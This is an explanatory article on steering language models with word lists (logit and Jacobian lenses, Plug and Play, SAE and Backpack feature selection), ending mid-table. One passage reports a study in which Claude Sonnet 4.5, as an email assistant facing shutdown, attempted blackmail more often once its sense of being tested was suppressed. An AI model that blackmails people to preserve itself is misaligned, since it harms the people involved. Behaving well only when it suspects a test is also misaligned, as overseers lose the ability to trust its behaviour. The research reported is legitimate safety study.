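# Keyword-based activation steering and detection of semantic concepts in language models

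## Tokens, activations and the three uses of a word list

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it processes text. It does not require retraining the model or changing the prompt. The goal is usually to make the model mention a concept, such as weddings or science, more or less often. A computer has no direct way to identify a concept, so researchers often use a word list, a short set of words that stands for the concept. Some papers call this list a bag of words.

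In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tried to make GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, talk about weddings whatever the prompt. They added a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and checked whether the generated text contained any of nine words: wedding, weddings, wed, marry, married, marriage, bride, groom and honeymoon. In the best setting, more than 90% of the steered texts did, against about 2% without steering.

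The 90% figure is how often the model wrote a wedding word, which may differ from how often it wrote about weddings. The size of the difference depends on what the added vector does between the prompt and the output.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them, and they match ordinary words only loosely. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows five tokens for one noun: "hair" and "Hair", each with and without a leading space, and "hairs" with a leading space. Other words have no token of their own. "Carol" is a single token in GPT-2, but "Carole" splits into "Car" and "ole". Anyone using a word list inside a model therefore has to translate it into tokens first.

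The model turns each token into a vector by looking it up in a table, the embedding matrix. In GPT-2-XL the vector has 1,600 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Each layer has two parts: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

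x_next = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

The running vector x is the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. They also called it a communication channel, because the layers affect one another only through it. Every layer adds a vector to the stream, so steering by adding a vector is the same kind of operation. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do remove information, so a steering vector added early may not reach the final layer intact.

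After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final residual-stream vector with each of these, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is that token's score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

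The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. If there were no layers in between, the embedding would go straight to the unembedding, and the model could do no more than guess the next token from the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack". Everything else a model does with context comes from what the layers add. (Real models also rescale the vector before the unembedding. The formulas here leave that step out, as much of the literature does.)

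### Adding a vector

The steering formula is short:

h → h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at some layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength, a number the researcher sets.

Suppose a model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, "wedding" and "invoice". The unembedding vector is (0.5, 2) for "wedding" and (2, 0) for "invoice". If the residual stream after the last layer is h = (1, 0), the logit for "wedding" is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 0.5, and the logit for "invoice" is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. Softmax gives "wedding" a probability of 1.65 / (1.65 + 7.39), or 18%.

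Adding v = (0, 1) at strength 1 changes h to (1, 1). This raises the logit for "wedding" to 2.5 and its probability to 62%. The probability of "wedding" rises to 92% at strength 2 and falls to 3% at strength −1, which subtracts v. The logit for "invoice" stays at 2 at every strength. Its probability drops from 82% to 38% at strength 1 only because the two probabilities must sum to one.

In the example, each token's logit changes by exactly α times the dot product of v with that token's unembedding vector. This holds in a real model only if v is added after the last layer, and researchers generally add it much earlier. Turner and colleagues got their best results by adding it well before the end of the network. Every later layer computes from the changed activations and can strengthen, weaken or change the effect. So a single vector can change the subject of a paragraph as well as the odds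 of the next token, and nobody can work out its full effect from the vector alone.

### Features and the logit lens

Turner and colleagues computed the vector v as the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. Researchers can also get v from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the model's activations.

SAEs answer an old annoyance. A single neuron in a language model tends to respond to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE tries to pull them apart. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of these methods, it does so in two steps:

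a = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = aW_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations a, and the function σ helps keep most of them at zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises using many features at once. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as x has entries, which would be 25,600 to 204,800 features for GPT-2-XL.

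*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One of the resulting features represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned up that feature to create *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's answers began to centre on the bridge.

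Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it switches on, and a decoder direction (f_j for feature j), which goes back into the stream when it does. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as the detecting half and the decoder as the generating half. To steer with a feature, a researcher fixes its activation at a chosen value or uses f_j as the steering vector v. The dictionary may be incomplete, so a concept someone cares about may have no feature. The copy x̂ is also never perfect, and small errors can build up in later layers.

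A dictionary with tens of thousands of unlabelled directions is not much use until someone works out what each one is for. The logit lens is a cheap way to start. It applies the unembedding, which the model itself uses only at the very end, to a vector from somewhere inside. For an SAE feature the formula is

ℓ_j = f_j W_U

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and ℓ_j has one score per token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature promotes directly. Zhang and colleagues mention a feature whose top tokens include "Food" and "food", which earns it the label "food". In the two-number model, the lens gives the direction (0, 1) a score of 2 for "wedding" and 0 for "invoice", so a researcher would label it a wedding direction.

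The lens assumes that a vector in the middle of the network means the same thing as it would at the end. This is roughly right in late layers but often wrong in early ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, proposes a correction called the Jacobian lens. It estimates the average effect of a vector at a given layer on the tokens the model writes, immediately or later. The basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so "wedding reception" has no direction of its own.

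An uninformative list of top tokens is weak evidence that a vector does nothing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which push a model to carry out a task such as flipping the sentiment of a sentence. It found that a vector can steer a model even when the logit lens does not reveal the task. To test this, the paper put each vector through the unembedding and counted how many of its top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task.

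### What the list is for

Papers on keyword-based steering use word lists for three different purposes, and readers can easily lose track of which one a given result depends on.

A list can be used to compute the push. The researcher adds up the probabilities the model gives to the listed words and finds the small change in the activations that would raise that total fastest. In the two-token example, the answer is the direction (−1.5, 2), the "wedding" vector minus the "invoice" vector. A push of length 1 in that direction raises "wedding" from 18% to 73%, compared with 62% for (0, 1). But nearly half of the extra gap between the two logits comes from pushing "invoice" down, because making other words less likely also raises the listed words' share.

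A researcher can use a word list to choose which SAE feature to steer with. The SAE has already supplied the directions, and the researcher looks for one whose logit-lens tokens match the list. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, did this matching for many features in GPT-2 small. They used a statistical test from biology that scores how strongly each feature favours a given set of tokens over the rest. Their sets included tokens made only of digits, several verb forms, and the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls.

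A word list can also be used to score the output, as in the wedding experiment. A keyword detector marks a text as containing the concept if words from the list occur in it, so it needs no access to the model's internals. Interpreting its results requires a baseline rate, which is how often the detector fires on text from the unsteered model. Turner and colleagues' 90% is informative because the same check gave about 2% without steering.

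An incomplete word list can be good enough to find a feature but not to detect every text about a concept. One of Bloom and Lin's features promoted girls' names, including Nicole, Louise and Lynn, which were missing from their list of 300. The list still led them to the feature because the names it did include were enough to make the feature stand out. A detector with the same list would have missed every text whose only name was Nicole.

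### A word is not the concept

A missing name is easy to add to a word list, but a harder problem is that a word is only evidence of a concept. "They exchanged rings in front of both families" describes a wedding and contains none of Turner and colleagues' nine words. "The groom led the horse back to its stable" and "the new government's honeymoon is over" each contain one and have nothing to do with weddings. Anthropic reports that the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates on pictures of the bridge as well as on mentions of it. A picture has no words to count, so the feature cannot be responding only to the name.

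Bloom and Lin ran into the problem while labelling features. Their test picked out feature 2896 as one that promotes boys' names and not girls'. When they looked more closely, it seemed to be about gender more generally. Common boys' names were not among the tokens it promoted most, titles such as "Mr" also scored high, and the tokens it suppressed most were strongly female. It often activated on punctuation following "he" or "his". Someone who picked it to make a model write about boys called Michael would have been steering a broader concept.

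The risk is greatest when researchers use the same word list both to judge a feature and to measure steering. Arad and colleagues judge a feature by the 20 tokens it most promotes under the logit lens, then measure steering by counting how often those tokens appear in the text. At a moderate strength, their hair feature produced a sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it produced the word "hair" over and over, which scores much higher by the count alone. To account for this, they excluded any strength at which the count averaged more than three per text and weighed the remaining counts against a measure of coherence.

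## Steering by the gradient of word probabilities

A word list can be used to compute a push to a model's activations because every operation between those activations and the next-token probabilities is differentiable. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) built on this idea a steering method meant to control the topic of GPT-2's writing without retraining the model. Retraining was a common approach at the time, but it was expensive.

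### The Plug and Play method

The method starts from Bayes' rule. A language model supplies p(x), the probability of a text x. To steer toward an attribute a, such as "about science", one needs p(x|a), the probability of x among texts that have the attribute:

p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) p(x)

The missing piece is p(a|x), a score for how well a text fits the attribute. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues built this score from a word list. They added up the probabilities that the model gives the listed words as its next token, and took the logarithm:

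log p(a|x) = log(p(w_1) + p(w_2) + … + p(w_k))

This score needs no training. Their science list had 48 words, from "astronomy" to "weigh", and their space list had 18.

The method then edits the key and value vectors that each layer of GPT-2 stores for every token it has read. When the model computes the next token, its attention blocks compare the current position with the stored keys and copy in the values of the tokens that match best. Earlier text influences the prediction only through these stored vectors, so editing them changes how that text affects the prediction without changing the text itself.

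To write one token, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs the model forward, reads off the next-token probabilities and computes the score above.
2. It runs a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the score back through the layers. This gives the gradient g, the derivative of the score with respect to each number in the stored keys and values.
3. It adds a scaled copy of the gradient to a running change ΔH, which starts at zero: ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ. Here α is the step size, and the exponent γ sets how much the length of the gradient affects the length of the step.
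4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 with the edited keys and values. The authors used 3 to 10 rounds, and 3 for word lists.
5. It runs the model forward once more with the final edits and samples the next token from the new probabilities.

The method has two adjustments for word lists. It edits only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent text. It also divides the gradient by the largest gradient norm so far in the passage, instead of the current norm, so that a weak gradient makes only a small change. The aim is for a listed word to appear at least once in the passage, not at every token.

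A method that only chases the list soon writes nonsense, so the authors tied it to the original model in two ways. One was a penalty inside the objective: 0.01 times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the steered and unsteered predictions. The other was to sample from a blend of the two:

p_final ∝ p_steered^0.9 × p_original^0.1

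Probabilities are exponentials of logits, so this blend keeps 90% of every change that steering makes to the logits. It restrains steering only mildly, and the text still degrades when the step size is too large. Steered toward science at the usual step size of 0.01, GPT-2 continued "The potato" with a claim about researchers at Johns Hopkins University. At 0.05, it wrote a sentence and a half and then repeated "experiment" to the end. Lowering α or stopping the edits after the first 20 tokens prevents this.

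### Which words the gradient favours

The backward pass begins at the logits, and the derivative there is short enough to work out by hand. Let S be the summed probability of the listed words. Under softmax, a small increase in the logit of word i raises that word's own probability at the rate p(i) − p(i)² and lowers every other word's probability at the rate p(i) times that word's probability. Adding these effects up over the list gives the derivative of S: p(i) − p(i)S if word i is on the list, and −p(i)S if it isn't. The logarithm divides both by S:

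listed word: p(i)/S − p(i)

any other word: −p(i)

Suppose the list has two words, with probabilities 0.02 and 0.005, so their sum S is 0.025. The first word gets a push of 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78, and the second gets 0.2 − 0.005 = 0.195. An unlisted word with probability 0.3 gets −0.3. The pushes over the whole vocabulary always sum to zero.

A listed word that is four times as likely as another gets four times the push. A listed word with a probability of one in a million gets almost none, unless the rest of the list is just as unlikely. The context therefore largely determines which listed word gets the most push.

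This follows from taking the log of a sum. With a sum of logs instead, each listed word would have received 1 − k p(i), where k is the number of words on the list. In the example, the two values would be nearly the same, 0.96 and 0.99. A sum of logs is high only when every listed word is likely at once, including "flask" and "funnel" in a sentence about potatoes, whereas the log of the sum is high when any one of them is likely.

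Favouring words that already fit helps the text stay fluent, but a listed word may fit for the wrong reason. The paper also tests odd pairings of prompt and topic, with the step size doubled or tripled. When steered toward space from the prompt "The pizza", GPT-2 wrote about a restaurant with plenty of seating space, then about "additional space spaces". The word "space" is already likely in a sentence about restaurant seating, so the gradient favours it, and the objective doesn't distinguish floor space from outer space.

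### What the raters found

Dathathri and colleagues tested the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is small by today's standards. They used seven topics: science, military, legal, computers, space, politics and religion. They generated three samples for each combination of a topic and one of 20 opening phrases, which gave 420 samples per variant. Nine annotators read texts in pairs, without knowing which variant had produced them, and marked one, both or neither as on topic. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5. As an automatic check, the researchers measured perplexity using a different language model, the original GPT. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

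| Variant | On topic | Fluency (1–5) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 |
| Steering and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 |
| Direct reweighting of outputs | 35.7% | 3.48 | 32.1 |

(The paper's running text gives the first two percentages the wrong way round.)

Reranking means generating ten samples, discarding the repetitive ones and keeping those with the highest list score. It adds less than five points here because unsteered GPT-2 seldom writes about the topic. In the sentiment experiments, which used a small trained classifier in place of the word list, reranking alone raised accuracy from 19.3% to 41.5%, since unsteered samples are often positive or negative by chance. For topics, nearly all the gain comes from the gradient, which lowers fluency by about a fifth of a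 point and raises perplexity by about four.

The last row of the table is a baseline called weighted decoding, which multiplies the probability of every listed word by 11 and samples from the five most likely tokens, without changing the activations. Its 35.7% comes from a separate round of paired comparisons, and a method's score depends partly on its opponent. Steering with reranking scored 51.7% against the other variants and 47.8% against weighted decoding. It scored 56.0% against CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained to follow topic codes, and CTRL scored 50.0%. The fair gap between steering and weighted decoding is therefore about 12 points (47.8% against 35.7%), not 16.

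Results also varied a lot between topics. Steering with reranking reached 69.4% for politics but only 27.2% for military. Weighted decoding seems to have done better on military, at 33.3%, and much better on legal, at 63.3% against 40.6%. The military word list may be part of the problem, because it includes "general", "major", "private", "company", "service" and "leave", which are common words in other senses, and the gradient favours whichever listed words are already likely. But the politics list includes "order", "power" and "brief" and did best, so ambiguous words can't be the whole explanation.

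The paper's summary lists a perplexity of 32 for weighted decoding, but the per-topic perplexities average 42, so the method's apparent advantage in perplexity may not be real. Weighted decoding also produced the most repetitive texts, with a ratio of distinct to total words of 0.29, compared with 0.37 for unchanged GPT-2.

### Why words outside the list rose too

At the logits, the gradient lowers the score of every unlisted word, but the steered texts still contained many related words that weren't on the lists. In one science sample, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", the first listed word to appear.

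Weighted decoding differs in that it changes the final probabilities. In the two-word example, it raises the listed words from 0.02 and 0.005 to 0.176 and 0.044 after rescaling, and lowers every other word by a fifth, whether related, like "philosophers", or unrelated, like "carpet". Related words can become more likely only after a listed word appears in the text and changes the context.

The gradient method changes the logits only indirectly, by adjusting the stored keys and values to make a keyword such as "laws" more likely. The model uses many of the same activations to produce other words of scholarly prose, so those words become more likely too. The authors attribute the method's advantage over weighted decoding to this spillover. One or two samples can illustrate the spillover, but measuring its extent requires knowing which direction inside the network promotes each word.

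### The Jacobian lens

A backward pass gives the right direction for one word in one context. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages such derivatives over many contexts to give each token one fixed direction per layer.

Let h be the residual stream at an inner layer and h_final the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token position or a later one. A small push δ to h changes h_final by approximately Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of each number in h_final with respect to each number in h. The logit of token t is the dot product of h_final with that token's unembedding vector u, so it changes by

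Δz ≈ u · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

The token's direction at the inner layer is v = Jᵀu. Among all steering vectors of a given length, the one along v raises the token's logit most.

The two-number model from the previous section shows how J corrects the logit lens, which ignores the layers between the push and the output. The unembedding vectors were (0.5, 2) for "wedding" and (2, 0) for "invoice". Suppose the layers in between turn a push of (a, b) into (a, a + b). Multiplying by Jᵀ then gives an inner direction of (2.5, 2) for "wedding" and (2, 0) for "invoice", so a push of (1, 0) raises "wedding" by 2.5 and "invoice" by 2. The logit lens predicts increases of 0.5 and 2, and would therefore label the push an invoice direction.

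In a real network, J differs from prompt to prompt. Anthropic's researchers average it over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text, over every position in them and over all later positions. They do this to keep the model's general tendency to output a word, which a derivative from a single prompt mixes with the concept's particular use in that prompt.

The averaged matrix is useful only at some depths. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are noise. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens tends to pick up concepts earlier than the logit lens, and in the last several layers the two largely agree. *J-Space* (Louapre, 2026) compares them on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

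### Adding up the directions of a word list

With a direction for every token, the simplest way to steer toward a word list is to add the listed words' directions together. To first order, adding β(v_1 + … + v_k) to the residual stream changes the logit of any word i by

Δz_i ≈ β (v_i · v_1 + v_i · v_2 + … + v_i · v_k)

So a word rises according to how much its direction overlaps with the directions of the listed words, even if it is not on the list. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use the one-word version of this formula to predict the side effects of steering. For example, when they push along the direction for "elephant", the predicted rise of every other word is proportional to the dot product of its direction with the "elephant" direction. A table of dot products between word directions therefore predicts the whole pattern of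 side effects.

Suppose ten listed words have directions of length 1, and the directions of any two words on the topic, listed or not, have a dot product of 0.2. A push of length 1 along one listed word's direction raises that word's score by 1 and the score of every other word on the topic by 0.2. Pushing along the sum of all ten directions raises each listed word's score by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and each unlisted word's by 10 × 0.2 = 2. The sum has length 5.3, so scaling it to length 1 reduces these increases to 0.53 and 0.38.

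With a push of the same size, then, each of the ten listed words gains about half as much as it would if steered alone, while a related word not on the list gains almost twice as much as it would from steering toward one listed word. A longer list shifts the push from individual words toward what they have in common, because the shared parts add up while the parts specific to each word are diluted. If the words have little in common, the sum is a weak push toward each of them.

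The Plug and Play gradient has the same structure with different weights. Carried back to the residual stream, it is a weighted average of the listed words' directions minus a weighted average of all words' directions. The first average weights each listed word by p(i)/S, and the second weights every word by its current probability. So the gradient points from the model's current predictions toward the listed words that suit the context. A plain sum gives all listed words equal weight and subtracts nothing. Part of it may therefore be a component that all word directions share, which raises every logit equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Murphy and Brostow subtract the average direction before comparing words.

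These formulas are exact only for very small pushes, and steering pushes aren't small. Murphy and Brostow's standard push is as long as a typical activation vector. At that size, the formulas are more reliable for predicting which words' probabilities rise most than for predicting how much they rise.

The overlaps seem to depend more on language than on the individual model. Murphy and Brostow compared word directions across 23 language models from five families. On a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0 and matching ones score 1, models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers. The unembedding vectors alone gave 0.64, so the layers in between add to the agreement. They also rotated word directions from one model into another model's space and steered with them there. The rotation, fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others, kept 92% of the steering effect of the best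 unrestricted linear map. If steering with a list also affects certain unlisted words in one model, it will probably affect many of the same words in another.

### Swapping and injecting concepts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers tested the lens directions on their own Claude models. Their main method is to measure how much of two words' directions an activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If h is the activation and the columns of V are the two directions, the amounts are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and the new activation is h + V(c_swapped − c).

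Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it chose soccer. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such replacements put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

The next experiments swapped words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model outputs 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the output to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap made the answer that matches the new word the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

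The researchers also tested whether one swap works for several questions. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about its capital, language and continent, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the activations, which left little to exchange.

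In the injection experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to name the thought. While the model read the question, they added the lens direction for "lightning" at every token. The model then reported lightning, without having written the word earlier in its reply. Across 100 concepts, it named the planted one in a majority of trials. Whereas the Plug and Play update raises a word's chance of coming next, adding a lens direction to the user's message made the word available for the model to use when the conversation called for it.

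Word directions carry much of what the model can report about a concept but little of what else it represents about that concept. In one experiment, an algorithm chose 16 word directions, in effect a word list, and approximated a concept's average activations with their weighted sum. This sum accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the concept's activations. Swapping one concept for another along it still put the new answer in the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the swap used the remaining 93% or so of the variance.

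Some behaviour doesn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo over Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. Steering with the word "French" may therefore change what a model says about the language without changing the language it writes in.

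In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". To suppress these concepts, the researchers listed about thirty such tokens and removed their directions from the activations. The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

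### What a reviewer disputed

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, announced commentaries the company had invited from outside experts. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote the most technical one, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He accepts the central finding that models keep intermediate concepts in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He and two colleagues reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from China. His objections concern how well word directions represent concepts, a question that matters more for steering than for the paper's larger theory.

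One limitation is that vocabulary entries don't match concepts one-to-one. Nanda thinks a model that computes twenty-two on its way to an answer probably has a direction for that number. But many models split numbers into single digits, and the lens covers only single tokens, so it has no entry for twenty-two in those models. Louapre adds that the vocabulary also has several entries for one concept, such as word fragments, near-synonyms and translations, and single entries with several meanings.

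Nanda also expects the averaged directions to be noisy, and he thinks noise does more harm in steering than in reading. Removing a word's direction removes only part of the concept, and a researcher who steers more strongly to compensate also amplifies the error in the direction.

Nanda's most specific challenge concerns the two-step questions. Suppose a model answers "the capital of the country that makes champagne" by combining a general Frenchness with a general sense of "capital city". Swapping France for another country would then change the answer even if the model never computed "France" as a separate step. The researchers compared swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer itself, and found that the intermediate swaps took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth. If both worked through a shared Frenchness, they should take effect at the same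 depth. Nanda finds this persuasive, though on some prompts in his own replication the two swaps were about equally effective.

Nanda is more doubtful about the blackmail experiment. Removing the directions for "fake" and "testing" may only stop the model from writing those words. Once a model has written that a scenario looks like a test, that sentence affects everything it writes afterward, so the experiment may have changed the model's behaviour by changing its vocabulary. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test. The researchers conclude only that awareness of the test was one cause among others, since the model declined to blackmail in 93% of runs even with the words removed. The same dispute applies to any steering with a word list, because the steering always affects the model's use of the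 words as well as the concepts they stand for.

### Cost, context and place of intervention

Both methods use the derivative of a word's score with respect to activations. Plug and Play needs only a word list in advance, but it recomputes the derivative for every token it generates. With three rounds per token, it runs three backward passes and several forward passes, while the ordinary model runs one forward pass. Generating and reranking ten samples takes ten times as much computation.

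The Jacobian lens needs most of its computation in advance. Each prompt in the average takes one backward pass for each number in the residual stream. Anthropic used a thousand prompts, but Nanda reports good results with ten prompts of 128 tokens. For a model as wide as GPT-2-XL, with 1,600 numbers, ten prompts take 16,000 backward passes. Plug and Play uses that many to generate about 5,300 tokens of text, though its passes differ in length. Once the lens is computed, steering toward any word or list of words takes a single vector addition. Anthropic has released its code, and Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, publishes ready-made lenses for dozens of open models.

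A lens direction is computed in advance, so it doesn't adapt to the sentence being steered. After "The judge cited several", the most likely word on the science list is "laws", and the Plug and Play gradient pushes mostly toward that word. The summed lens directions push "laws", "flask" and "gravity" in the same proportions after any phrase. A lens direction is therefore easier to study, since it can be inspected once and reused, but it is cruder in any particular sentence, where the real derivative may point somewhere else. The Plug and Play gradient accounts only for the next token, so it can't steer toward a word that would fit better ten tokens later. The lens counts effects on all later tokens, and Nanda reports that most of its measured advantage over the logit lens comes from this.

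The two methods also intervene in different places. Plug and Play edits the keys and values of the last five tokens, layer by layer. This changes what the model retrieves from those tokens, and it must repeat the edit as the model generates more text. Researchers can add a lens direction to the residual stream at whatever layers and positions they choose. Adding it only to the user's message, as in the injection experiment, can still affect an answer many tokens later.

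## Choosing internal features by the words they promote

A word list can also work as a search query over directions that already exist. A sparse autoencoder supplies tens of thousands of candidates, and the model's own layers contain thousands more. The search has four steps:

1. Apply the logit lens to each candidate direction to get one score for every token.
2. Sort the tokens by score and keep the top 20 or so.
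3. Count how many of them stand for words on the list, treating "hair", "Hair" and "hairs" as one word.
4. Keep the features with the most matches and amplify them while the model writes.

The first three steps use only the weights, so a researcher can search a whole dictionary without running any text. Chance matches cause little trouble. If a list contains ten of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a feature with 20 random top tokens has a 0.4% chance of matching one of them. Among 25,600 such features, about 100 would match one token by accident, but probably none would match two.

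Step 4 is less certain, because most features still have several layers to pass through before the output.

### Vectors inside the feed-forward layers

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, searched the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 before researchers commonly trained SAEs on language models. A feed-forward layer compares its input x with a set of fixed key vectors k_i. It then adds up the matching value vectors v_i, each weighted by how strongly its key responded:

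FFN(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … , where m_i = f(x · k_i)

The model adds each term m_i v_i, a value vector v_i scaled by a weight m_i, to the residual stream. If the unembedding is applied at that point, the term multiplies the probability of token w by e^(m_i v_i · u_w), where u_w is the token's unembedding vector, and softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The weight m_i changes with the text but the dot product v_i · u_w doesn't, so each value vector has one fixed ranking of the vocabulary.

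To test whether these rankings are meaningful, Geva and colleagues sampled 120 value vectors from the smallest GPT-2 and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in each vector's 30 top tokens. One vector's list included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". The students linked 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. The 21-point gap matters more than the 37% because people find patterns even in arbitrary word lists. When only patterns of meaning were counted, and not grammatical ones, the figures were 24.9% and 4%, again a gap of about 21 points.

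The team then used the lists to steer GPT-2, and cut the toxicity of its output by almost half by increasing the weights of only ten value vectors. Increasing a vector's weight makes some words more likely, which leaves less probability for toxic words. This fits the paper's other main finding, that feed-forward layers determine the next token mostly by promoting it and much less by suppressing the alternatives.

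### Topic control in Backpack models

In an ordinary transformer, later layers can change whatever a value vector contributes. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed an architecture without that problem. A Backpack model has 16 vectors for each token in its vocabulary, which the paper calls sense vectors. To predict the next token, it adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

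o = Σ_j Σ_l α_lj C(x_j)_l

Here C(x_j)_l is the l-th sense vector of the j-th token, and α_lj is a non-negative weight. A transformer computes the weights from the text but can't alter the sense vectors, and their weighted sum goes straight to the unembedding. Projecting a sense vector onto the vocabulary therefore gives exactly the logits it contributes in any text, up to scaling by its weight. One sense vector of "science" promotes "fiction", "literacy" and "denial", another promotes "settled", and a third promotes "experiments" and "rats".

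To steer toward a topic, Hewitt and colleagues write the word list as a vector b with a 1 at each listed word and a 0 everywhere else. They score every sense vector C with a normalised dot product, where E holds the unembedding vectors:

s(C) = b · (EᵀC) / max(EᵀC)

A sense vector's score is the sum of the logits it gives to the listed words, divided by the highest logit it gives to any word. Suppose the list is "arts" and "culture", and two sense vectors both give these words logits of 3 and 2. If the first vector's highest logit is 4, it scores 5/4 = 1.25. If the second vector's highest logit is 10, for "the", it scores 5/10 = 0.5. Dividing by the highest logit penalizes the second vector because amplifying it would mostly produce "the".

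The program sorts all the sense vectors by score, about 800,000 of them, and cuts the ranking at the 95th, 80th and 60th percentiles. Each group gets a factor δ that multiplies its weights α. At the middle of three strengths, δ is 2.2 for the top 20% of vectors, 1.5 for the next 20% and 1 for the rest. At the highest strength, the factors are 3.3, 3 and 1. (The cut at the 95th percentile has no effect, since the groups on either side of it get the same factor at every strength.)

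This selection is very loose, since a one-word list boosts 40% of all sense vectors. It is workable because the method multiplies existing weights, and a sense vector contributes only when its token is already in the text, so the boost changes the emphasis among vectors the model was already using. The boost also fades, because δ for each sense vector falls back toward 1 as the total of the positive logits it gives to the words written so far grows.

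The team compared this with the Plug and Play method on 17 topics, using lists of one to three words, such as "family" or "fitness, health". A separate topic classifier evaluated 500 samples per topic. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text, with a maximum score of 1. The third column appears to give the share of output tokens that come from the word list.

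| Method | On topic | Tokens from the list | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unchanged | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
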